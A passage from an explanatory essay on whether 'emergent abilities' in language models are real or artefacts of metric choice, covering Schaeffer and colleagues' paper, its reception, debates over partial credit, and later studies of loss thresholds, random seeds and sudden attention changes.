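Statisticians call the risk of finding chance jumps among many noisy curves the problem of multiple comparisons, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that claims of emergence have not allowed for it. They count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million. (Their own figures multiply to about 88,000.)

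The real number of curves must be lower, since many of the metrics seem to apply to only one task each. Two metrics per task would give 4,400 curves, which is still enough for the argument. If noise made one curve in a thousand look like a jump, and the curves were independent, we would expect four or five apparent jumps, with about a 99% chance of at least one.

But the paper doesn't estimate how often noise has this effect, so we can't use it to work out how many of the reported cases are accidents. Some certainly aren't. For example, GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 0.9% to 80% on a test of 2,000 problems, where the sampling error is about one percentage point.

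Searching for a metric that makes a jump disappear raises a similar worry. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people had chosen accuracy before they knew how it would change with scale, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had picked their smooth metrics afterwards, a different one for each jump they wanted to remove. Another reader answered that edit distance and the Brier score are almost as natural as accuracy, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would continue to look gradual under both metrics.

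The objection is weak for the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics. It is stronger for token edit distance, which Schaeffer and colleagues adapted from an older measure that counts characters. The arithmetic test would have been more convincing if they had named the metric before seeing any GPT-3 results, or had shown that several other partial-credit metrics gave the same smooth curve.

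### What the paper claimed, and how the claim changed

Schaeffer and colleagues stated their view most boldly in their first abstract, from April 2023, where they wrote that existing claims of emergent abilities "are creations of the researcher's analyses" and that they had found "strong supporting evidence" for their view. They dropped both phrases from the abstract in the next version, in May, but the main text remained confident. By the time the paper appeared in December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they had weakened several central statements.

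| Subject | Preprint, May 2023 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| The role of the metric | "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities" | "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" |
| Cases already published | They "might likely be a mirage" | Only "some" of them "appear to be mirages" |
| A rival theory, in which the power law itself has a break and the jumps are real | Contrasted with their own | "Both explanations could be true" |

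In both versions of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues state that nothing in it should be taken to mean that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. This statement is in the closing discussion of the preprint and at the start of a new limitations section in the NeurIPS version. In that new section, they also concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgment might itself have thresholds, though they knew of no studies on whether it does.

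The NeurIPS version only partly softened the claim. Its abstract still attributes emergent abilities in general, not just "some" of them, to the choice of metric and not to "fundamental changes in models with scale". A figure caption still describes them as created by the chosen metrics. Readers who saw only the title, abstract and figures would have thought the paper made the stronger claim.

The tests are good evidence for the weaker claim, that metrics made some published jumps look sharper than the underlying change. They are too limited to show that metrics account for all of the jumps, because they consist of tests on two arithmetic tasks in one family of models, tests on a selection of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, and a count of metrics that is hard to interpret.

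### The reception

The paper won one of two Outstanding Main Track Paper awards at NeurIPS 2023, which received 13,300 submissions (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). The announcement printed the abstract of the May preprint, in which "alleged emergent abilities evaporate"; the conference version uses "disappear" instead.

News reports had appeared months earlier, including one from the authors' own university, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). It reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, but the paper's total is 39. It also describes the 25 as revealing "continuous, linear growth" in ability, whereas the BIG-Bench analysis found only that most metrics showed no jumps. Metrics that hardly any task used would also be expected to show none.

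Schaeffer was less guarded with Stanford HAI than in the paper, saying that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The HAI article concludes that people need not worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), and quotes Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments did not test this. They showed smooth curves for existing models on known tasks, and were not used to forecast a model's abilities before it was built.

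Futurism wrote that, according to the Stanford team, the glimmers of general intelligence in current models were "all just an illusion". The paper is about the shape of performance curves and does not claim that large models' abilities are unreal. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers, whether that ability appeared suddenly or gradually. In 2024, a letter in a newsletter, *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior*, cited the paper to support the view that such scenarios will probably remain fictional.

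Some early accounts were more careful. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* reported that the researchers had not ruled out emergent abilities and had not examined a prominent candidate, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. In Quanta Magazine, Koyejo said that claims of emergence depend as much on how researchers "choose to measure" as on what the models do. The magazine also quoted Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, who thought the paper was "not the full story" because other studies had found jumps under continuous metrics.

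Some summaries of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues are still imprecise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautiously says that emergent abilities "might be a mirage", but it cites the paper's results as showing that loss and token probabilities follow a smooth power law. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that law for their calculation, and on GPT-3 they measured edit distance instead.

Vice's *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers* quotes an email in which the authors wrote that "there's no giant leap of capability". They gave an example from baseball. If a coach records how far each player hits the ball on average, the scores will spread out evenly. If the coach records only whether that average exceeds 325 feet, most players will score 0 and the best will score 1. The authors wrote that nobody should be surprised by the gap, but that both metrics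 are valid.

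## Why prefer a score that gives no partial credit?

If distance and a 325-foot cutoff are both valid ways to score a hitter, a coach has to choose between them based on what the score is for. One reason to use the cutoff is that a ball that clears the fence is a home run, while one that falls just short is often an easy catch. Defenders of emergent abilities argue that many tasks given to language models work the same way, and that a score with no credit for near misses therefore measures the right thing.

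### What the user wants

Wei argues against partial credit using the example of 15 + 23. If you ask ChatGPT for the sum, you want 38. Wei grants that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but thinks that partial credit for 37 doesn't help to test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

The possible rules give different results even on a problem this small. The table treats each character as one token, and its last column accepts any answer within 10% of the right one. BIG-Bench seems to have used a rule of that kind, judging by the metric name "numeric_match_with_0_1_relative_error", which Schaeffer and colleagues list.

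| Answer to 15 + 23 | Exact match | Edits needed | Size of error | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 37 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 98 | 0 | 1 | 60 | No |
| −2.591 | 0 | 6 | 40.6 | No |

Stanford HAI had criticized exact match for treating an error of one digit as no better than an error of a billion digits. Token edit distance only partly corrects this, because it counts edits and ignores the size of the error. It rates 98 as highly as 37 and higher than 40, although 98 is the furthest from the correct answer of any in the table.

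Exact string match is a little arbitrary too. When the target is "38", it gives 0 to "thirty-eight", which would satisfy anyone who asked the question. Strictly, Wei's argument supports scoring whether the answer is right, and exact string match is an easily computed approximation to that.

Wei's other reason is that benchmarks influence research, because people work to improve their scores on them. Suppose model A gets exactly one digit wrong in every five-digit answer, while model B gets 70% of the answers completely right and every digit wrong in the rest. The average edit distance is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A team that chose the model with the lower edit distance would pick A, even though it never gets an answer completely right.

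This is a good reason not to judge a finished model by edit distance alone. It is a weaker reason to avoid partial credit during development. The training loss also gives partial credit, and GPT-3 learned to add exactly by being trained to lower it. A team comparing two training methods on small models would learn nothing from a test on which both score zero. Wei says a smooth metric would be very significant if it could forecast exact-match scores, though he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

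### Tasks that need every step

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a 1-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps gradually get higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the heights vary from jump to jump in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An athlete who averages 80 centimetres almost never clears the hurdle. At an average of 90 centimetres the chance is 2%, at 100 it is 50%, and at 110 it is 98%.

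Barak agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that many abrupt curves disappear under other metrics. But he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of things right. One wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can make everything after it wrong.

If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the job correctly 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues used this calculation, with tokens in place of steps, to attribute sudden jumps to the choice of metric. Barak concludes instead that if the job is worthless unless all 50 steps are right, the steep curve accurately shows how often the model does something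 useful.

The calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so it makes the rise look later than it need be. A model that gets 95% of steps right on the first try and then notices and fixes half of its mistakes would finish 28% of the jobs instead of 8%.

Barak adds that we may not know how to split a complex task into simpler parts, especially before we have solved it. We know the parts of an addition problem in advance, since they are the digits of the answer. For an unsolved mathematical problem, the list of steps is part of the solution, so an examiner wouldn't know what to give partial credit for. Barak concludes that even if we could precisely predict the loss of a model trained with a given number of operations, we might not be able to say which tasks it could solve that a model trained with a tenth as many couldn't.

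Some finer measures don't require splitting the task. Researchers can let the model try each problem thousands of times and count its successes, as Hu and colleagues did. This needs only a way to check the final answer, but it takes a lot of computation when successes are rare. They can also measure the probability the model assigns to a correct solution, which requires a written solution. Barak's point is therefore strongest for new problems that are also hard to check, and much weaker for the benchmark tasks in this dispute, which come with answers.

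### The case for partial credit

Matthew Barnett posted the abstract of Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper on LessWrong in May of that year, and one reader there defended partial credit. The reader could easily imagine wanting to reward nearly correct answers even before knowing anything about emergence, and considered the multiple-choice grade a fairly natural metric but exact string match less so.

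This reader conceded that teachers don't normally give students partial credit, and suggested that this might be why AI researchers had overlooked it. But the reader thought teachers don't give it because it takes more work to mark, and because nobody can look up the probabilities a student assigns to different answers.

Mathematics examiners often give marks for correct working when the final answer is wrong. But a student who writes only "37" for 15 + 23 usually gets nothing, even though the first digit is right. Human marking is therefore a good precedent for giving credit for correct steps, but not for counting the correct characters in a bare answer.

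Sanmi Koyejo, senior author on the 2023 paper, told Quanta Magazine that one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third, which is closer to giving method marks. This is informative for addition because the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while any other digit may also depend on a carry. A model that gets the last digit right and the others wrong has probably learned part of the procedure. An average edit distance hides that pattern because it combines the errors in all the digits into one number.

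A pass mark can also hide progress that a developer would want to see. The athlete whose average jump rises from 50 to 80 centimetres has improved a great deal but still clears no hurdles. Schaeffer and colleagues call a task and a metric "distinct and meaningful choices", and they base the choice of metric on its purpose. They say continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and people who prefer a task-level measure may need a lot of test data to measure low success rates.

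This defence works only if the progress a smooth metric shows is progress at the task. Wei and colleagues thought exact match was the only sensible metric for two of their tasks, one of them unscrambling words. These tasks test whether a model can manipulate the words it receives, so credit for producing similar text would miss the point. If each letter is a token, a model that copies the scrambled "lisnet" unchanged is two edits away from "listen", although it has unscrambled nothing.

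Wu and Lo checked this on BIG-Bench's word-unscrambling task. Exact match showed the usual jump, while token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, and the two scores were poorly correlated. They also tried a similarity score built from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that links text with images, but it was no better. They concluded that even a perfect forecast of the similarity score would be too noisy to convert back into an exact-match score.

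On multiple-choice questions, the Brier score can favour a model that picks the wrong option. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the correct metric for such questions should reflect how well a model distinguishes right options from wrong ones. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 0.45, a wrong option 0.50 and another wrong option 0.05. A second model gives the correct option 0.30 and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.56 against 0.65, but only the second picks the correct option. (Someone who could see the probabilities might still prefer the first, which has all but ruled out two of the wrong answers.)

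The main opponent of partial credit on LessWrong complained that Schaeffer and colleagues had picked their metrics after seeing the curves, and added that nobody had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to display emergence. This reader also argued that accuracy often corresponds to real-world rewards, which is true of only some tasks.

### Arithmetic, translation and computer programs

A near miss deserves credit if someone can use it, either as it stands or after a repair that costs less than starting again.

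In arithmetic, a near miss is usually useless. A bookkeeper who knows that one digit of a total is wrong, but not which one, has to do the sum again, so the model's answer saves no work. A near miss can still serve as an estimate, as when someone who wants to know roughly what a shopping basket will cost uses 37 in place of 38, but then the right measure is the size of the error, not token edit distance. Wei's argument is sound for his own example, and it also applies to the sums on which Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3.

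Translation is different because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Exact match would give 0 to nearly all of them, including excellent ones, because they differ from the reference. A clumsy translation of a letter can also be useful to someone who doesn't know the language. So translation needs a score that gives partial credit, and researchers have long used BLEU.

But some near misses in translation do more harm than others. If a medicine leaflet says "do not take with alcohol", a translation that drops "not" is dangerous, yet BLEU would penalize it about as much as one that drops an unimportant word. Partial credit also doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. Berti and colleagues cite a case, reported by Jacob Steinhardt in 2022, in which scores for translating French into English jumped even under BLEU. BLEU can fall steeply when a model makes only slightly more errors, so we can't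 tell from that jump whether the translations suddenly became more useful to readers.

The value of a nearly correct computer program depends on how long it takes to fix. If a programmer would need four hours to write a program by hand, a faulty draft that takes ten minutes to fix saves most of that time, while one whose fault takes five hours to find is worse than no draft. Edit distance can't distinguish them. For example, leaving out a closing bracket and writing "<" instead of "<=" are both one-token errors. The computer will usually refuse to run the program with the missing bracket and report an error near the right line, but the wrong comparison may go unnoticed until a rare input exposes it.

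How hard a program is to fix also depends on who has it. For someone who can't program and has nobody to ask, a draft that almost works is as useless as a wrong sum, so a task-level measure is the right one. An experienced programmer might reasonably prefer a model whose drafts rarely run at first but are easy to fix over one whose drafts run more often but have obscure faults when they fail. A single benchmark score can't serve both people, whether or not it gives partial credit.

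### Importance, sharpness and inner change

A jump can matter to users, be sharp, or reflect a sudden change inside the model, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. Much of the debate conflates them. GPT-3's growing ability to unscramble words was useful, but its score rose steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues produced a sharp jump in their image-rebuilding networks, but it depended on an error cutoff they had chosen to produce it.

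Wei makes a good case that the jumps matter. When the share of correct sums rises from 1% to 80%, a tool that nobody could rely on becomes one that is right most of the time, even if edit distance falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues don't really dispute this, since they grant that the best metric may depend on what people want.

How sharp a jump looks depends on the metric and on the scale of the graph's vertical axis. *Agentic Large Language Models* is too quick to say that metrics such as accuracy show sharp jumps because "they are non-smooth, after all", since GPT-3's unscrambling score was also an accuracy score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy with extra test problems, plotted it on a logarithmic scale and described the improvement as smooth. Berti and colleagues object that, on the longer answers, the same graph shows accuracy going from under 10% to nearly 100%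 at the largest model size. They ask whether that isn't a significant jump, and for users it certainly is.

One LessWrong commenter on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper thought it unreasonable to require a break in the curve before calling an ability emergent, since an S-shaped curve is smooth and a change of scale can make it look straight. Another replied that a change of scale can also make a straight line look bent, so defining emergence by shape alone would make it trivial.

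Abrupt changes can be real even when everything underneath them is gradual. Such transitions are common in mathematics, according to March 2026 slides for a Stanford reading group on Schaeffer and colleagues, which give the example of cliques in random graphs. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the simplest interesting one is a triangle. If each pair of 1,000 points is joined with probability $p$, the chance that the graph contains at least one triangle is about 2% when $p$ is 0.0005 and about 99% when $p$ is 0.003. Over the same range, the expected number of triangles rises smoothly from 0.02 to 4.5. The steepness comes from asking whether there is any triangle at all, but the answer is still a fact about the graph.

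Wei's argument about what users want doesn't settle whether models change internally as they grow, because a user can want the answer 38 however the model arrives at it. He comes closest to claiming an internal change when he discusses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Small models do worse this way than when they answer directly, while large models do much better, and he thinks this underscores "qualitative changes in the model".

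But gradual improvement could produce the same reversal. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. A small model that gets each step right 80% of the time would reach the correct answer 11% of the time if it wrote out the steps, and might do better by answering directly, say 15% of the time. A larger model with 97% accuracy per step would succeed 74% of the time by writing out the steps, compared with perhaps 25% by answering directly. The better way to prompt the model would change even if nothing inside it had changed abruptly. Wei also mentions a task on which the loss itself has a kink, which would be stronger evidence of an abrupt change.

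We also can't safely infer from a smooth score that models learn gradually. Barnett took the paper as some evidence against the idea that "understanding is discontinuous", meaning that important abilities suddenly click together at some level. Another reader thought it very weak evidence, with good reason. Suppose a family of models learns to add each of the 100 possible pairs of digits suddenly, but each at a different model size. The average number of wrong digits would then fall in many small steps and look smooth on a graph.

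Berti and colleagues draw on work by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent. These three use the word as complexity scientists do, for when a system reorganizes so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. In a language model, Berti and colleagues would look for a small mechanism inside the network that tracks the ability, check whether altering that mechanism changes the behaviour, and ask whether it explains the behaviour without the details of individual weights. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a few abilities, but not for most of the 137 on Wei's list.

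Even an abrupt change in loss doesn't prove that a network changed suddenly inside. In an experiment published in 2022, Barak and his colleagues trained networks on parity problems, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly during training, but the weights that the networks gave to the relevant positions had been changing more gradually.

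## Do any jumps remain under continuous metrics?

A continuous metric jumped in the parity experiment, but the networks were small, the problem was artificial, and the jump came during training rather than between model sizes. Researchers have since found several similar jumps in language models, though most differ in some way from the jumps over model scale that Wei and colleagues described in 2022.

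Schaeffer and colleagues' count of hand-labelled cases doesn't settle whether any jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* treats the 8% of jumps that didn't come from exact string match or multiple-choice grade as abilities that remain emergent. But those jumps might also disappear under a different metric. Tasks on which someone has measured the loss or the probabilities directly provide better evidence.

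### Bends in the curve

Wei gives one such task in his blog post, converting text to the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on this task has what he calls "a large kink", which breaks the trend set by the smaller models. He also shows BIG-Bench tasks on which several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size. These tasks are weaker evidence because metrics such as BLEU can exaggerate a small change in the error rate.

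The loss was already falling before the kink and fell faster after it, much as GPT-3's three-digit addition improved slowly up to 6.7 billion parameters and then quickly. Extrapolating from the small models would have given a wrong prediction, even with a continuous metric. So the kink is better evidence that emergence is unpredictable than that it is sharp. But the evidence is a single curve through a handful of model sizes, and Wei doesn't say what caused the kink.

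*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a more systematic search. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the model's loss on its training text, instead of model size. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one with equal loss.

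On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model scored near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb.

The researchers also checked the two exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, with continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. This metric is a good test because a mere change in confidence doesn't raise it. If each letter is correct equally often and the four probabilities add up to 1, a model that ignores the question averages exactly 0.25, whether it always puts all its probability on A or spreads it evenly. The Brier score, too, was better than that of uniform guessing only when the loss was below about 2.2.

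The paper applies the same baseline to LaMDA's answers, which were some of Schaeffer and colleagues' best evidence. It assumes that they divided each Brier score by the number of options, since one of their scores would otherwise be implausibly low. Uniform guessing would then score 0.25 on questions with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat these scores, so the smaller models may have improved only in confidence. But one model above the guessing level isn't enough to tell whether the rise was sudden.

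The paper redefines an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If $L$ is the pretraining loss and $\eta$ the threshold, performance above chance is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as $L$ falls. Nothing in this formula requires a leap at the threshold, since $f$ can start from zero, and the paper describes scores that "gradually" climb below 2.2. A plot against model size would stretch the climb further. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, and ignoring any floor, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes 3.5 times as many parameters. What survives the continuous metrics is again a flat stretch followed by a bend.

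The evidence for the bend is also limited to checkpoints from the three long training runs. The researchers trained 28 other models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens each, but all of them finished near chance on the four harder tests. The researchers scored the mathematical word problems only by exact match, so a continuous metric might have shown earlier progress there. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and vocabulary, because the loss depends on both.

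In the paper, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved steadily from the start. This is some evidence against the objection that models below the threshold knew some answers but couldn't handle the format. The paper suggests that the exams are harder because they require outside knowledge, while RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer.

### Success and failure from the same design

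Most published curves show one training run per model size. Each run depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Runs with different seeds can produce different models from the same design and data, so a curve with one run per size can't show how much of a jump is due to the seed.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment in which 200 small transformers of each size were trained on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs solving most of the test problems and others almost none. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

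As a simplified example, suppose a successful run scores 95%, a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points from each model size to the next.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 5% and 95% equally |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

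A laboratory that trained one model of each size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single clean leap, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. It would have a 41% chance of seeing the score drop at least once as the models got larger. In either case the leap would be real, in that one model could do the task and the next smaller one couldn't. But the size at which it happened would depend partly on chance, and another laboratory repeating the work might find it at a different size.

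The researchers then tested whether exact match had created the clusters. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any single digit of the correct answer, because an average over the digits would hide one fatal mistake among 40 good predictions. They averaged these highest losses over all the problems. The runs still formed clusters under this continuous metric.

The use of loss matters here, because even a continuous metric can split one cluster of runs into two. Suppose runs differ in their log-odds of giving the correct token, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and that these log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The runs then form a single cluster on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale 23% fall below 0.1, another 23% fall above 0.9, and only 5% fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The loss for the same runs has just one peak, close to zero, and a long tail.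 Two clusters in the loss are therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of the metric than two clusters in accuracy or probability.

One change in the addition experiment was sudden even across the whole population of runs. Successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) per layer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* interprets this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, so an ability can become possible at a scale well below the one at which a typical model has it. Layers and heads come only in whole numbers, though, so no one can test whether the change would be gradual at sizes in between.

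On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models became wider. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Among the successful runs, accuracy improved throughout. Such a fall is another possible cause of the U-shaped curves that Wu and Lo studied, besides the mixing of easy and hard questions.

The researchers couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the models on news text mixed with MMLU questions. For the version with 0.5 billion parameters, they repeated this with 80 random seeds per mixture. When 10% of the training text came from MMLU, one cluster of models scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. The distribution of MMLU loss also had more than one peak, and a statistical test put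 the probability of such a result from a single-peaked distribution below 0.001. The loss on ordinary training text had one smooth peak.

On a four-option test, a score near 0% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The models in the lower cluster did not reply with one of the four letters, so the main difference between the clusters was whether a model had relearned the answer format. Using the right format is an ability, but few people would call it knowledge of law or history. The experiment also measures recovery from damage, which may not progress in the same way as learning from scratch.

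A grammar test avoids the problem of format. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second produces a correct question. In one experiment, models with three layers scored around 70% on such sentences. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored 0%, and their losses also formed separate clusters. The runs at 0% had consistently learned the wrong rule. Researchers who trained only one six-layer model could therefore have seen accuracy either rise sharply or fall to zero.

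### Jumps within a single training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks at when an ability appears during training and what changes inside the model at that moment. The researchers used Pythia, a set of open language models with up to 154 saved checkpoints per training run. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

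Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one test, the prompt was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. Others required the model to continue a numbered list or to name the right person in a sentence. On the copying test, all ten models of each size succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the training step at which the ability appeared varied widely from seed to seed.

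The probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of the run, so the rise may have been gradual within that interval.

A more serious objection is that probability can look abrupt when its logarithm does not. If the loss on the correct token fell steadily from 8 to 1 in seven equal steps, the probability would stay below 0.02 for the first five measurements and then rise to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37. On an ordinary graph this would look like a sudden jump, even though the loss had been improving at the same rate all along. Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly say that probability is the wrong continuous metric here, just as exact match was the wrong discrete one. (The objection has less force against the exam results above, because near 0.25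 a small rise in probability looks much the same on either scale.)

However, the objection can't explain a large jump late in training. A rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints means that the loss fell by 2.3 in 1,000 steps. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of 10.8, which would approach zero within about 5,000 steps if it fell steadily at that rate. If such a rise came at step 50,000, the loss must have fallen much faster then than before. A graph of the loss on each prompt would show how much faster, but the paper plots only the probability.

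The paper also tests what caused the jump. Each attention head produces a map of how much weight every token gives to each earlier token. Before the model could copy the string, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated its weight on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. The researchers inserted the maps for 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged. The earlier model then gave the correct token a much higher probability, which closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints.

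The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed, and lacked only attention to the right parts of the prompt. The measured effect is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt. They did check whether different copying prompts depended on the same heads in the 410-million-parameter models, and found that the sets for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random.

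The researchers plotted the loss itself on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern in advance. In one task, a transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. The loss on each output bit stayed flat, then dropped sharply when attention heads began attending to the right three inputs. With eight relevant inputs per bit, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, without the long plateau. This is good evidence that the search for an attention pattern can cause a sudden drop in loss, at least in small models on this kind of task.

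Language models trained on ordinary text go through a similar change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a score that Olsson and colleagues introduced in 2022 to measure how much a model gains from a longer context. The score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so it has no pass/fail threshold. In the models they studied, it changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as attention heads that continue repeated sequences were forming. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

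### Smooth averages made of many jumps

That small bump suggests that a smooth average can hide real jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that this is normal. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, which the network learns in order of how often they are useful.

A short derivation, given in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), shows how skills that a model either has or lacks can add up to a power law. Number the skills from most to least used, and let the frequency of skill $k$ be proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Suppose each missing skill adds the same amount of loss whenever the text calls for it. If a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss above the floor $E$ comes from all the rest:

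$$L - E \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the loss above the floor falls as a power of size. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, learning the thousandth skill would remove less than one part in 10,000 of that loss. This step would be too small to notice on the overall curve, but a test that depended entirely on the thousandth skill would go from failure to success.

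If the quantization model is right, even the smooth scaling law is no evidence of gradual learning. But the model doesn't prove that skills arrive in jumps. Michaud and colleagues found that skills in real language models have roughly the frequencies the model requires, but they call this finding tentative. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. It also predicts no improvement with size if skill frequencies fall exactly as $1/k$, contrary to what researchers observe.

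In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to recover such jumps from a smooth curve. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on every digit of 1,250 test answers. Grouping the digits by the shape of their loss curves separated the units, tens, hundreds and thousands, because the model learned them at different times. It didn't separate the digits that required a carry, the step GPT-3 often got wrong.

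They then divided each change in loss according to the direction in which the parameters had moved. The network had 9 million parameters, so training moved it through a space with 9 million dimensions. The researchers picked out a few dozen directions in which the loss curved most steeply and estimated how much movement along each one contributed to the change in loss on a given digit. When they grouped digits by how these contributions changed over training, 97% of the digits in one group had a carry, compared with at most 51% when they used the ordinary loss. More than a third of the groups had their most sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. The same method found groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, including one for the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

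Two features of the method make its results less conclusive than they look. Its formula for a breakthrough finds the point at which a curve accelerates most, but even a gentle curve has such a point. The formula can therefore show when a change happened but not whether it was abrupt, which readers must judge from the plotted curves. The researchers also excluded directions in which the average loss rose, digits whose partial loss increased, and outliers. For a typical direction in the addition experiment, excluding digits whose partial loss increased removed almost half of the digits. Schaeffer and colleagues' concern about multiple comparisons in BIG-Bench also applies here, because the method involves searching many partial curves for sudden changes. The carry group is reassuring because it matches a known step of the addition procedure that the researchers hadn't told the method about.

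Even a real jump on one task doesn't show that the model acquired a single skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that either a single reusable computation or several partial ones learned together could produce the same transition. Conversely, an example that draws on several skills may improve in several small steps and look smooth. The number of jumps in the loss is therefore a poor guide to how many things a model has learned.

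### From training steps to model size

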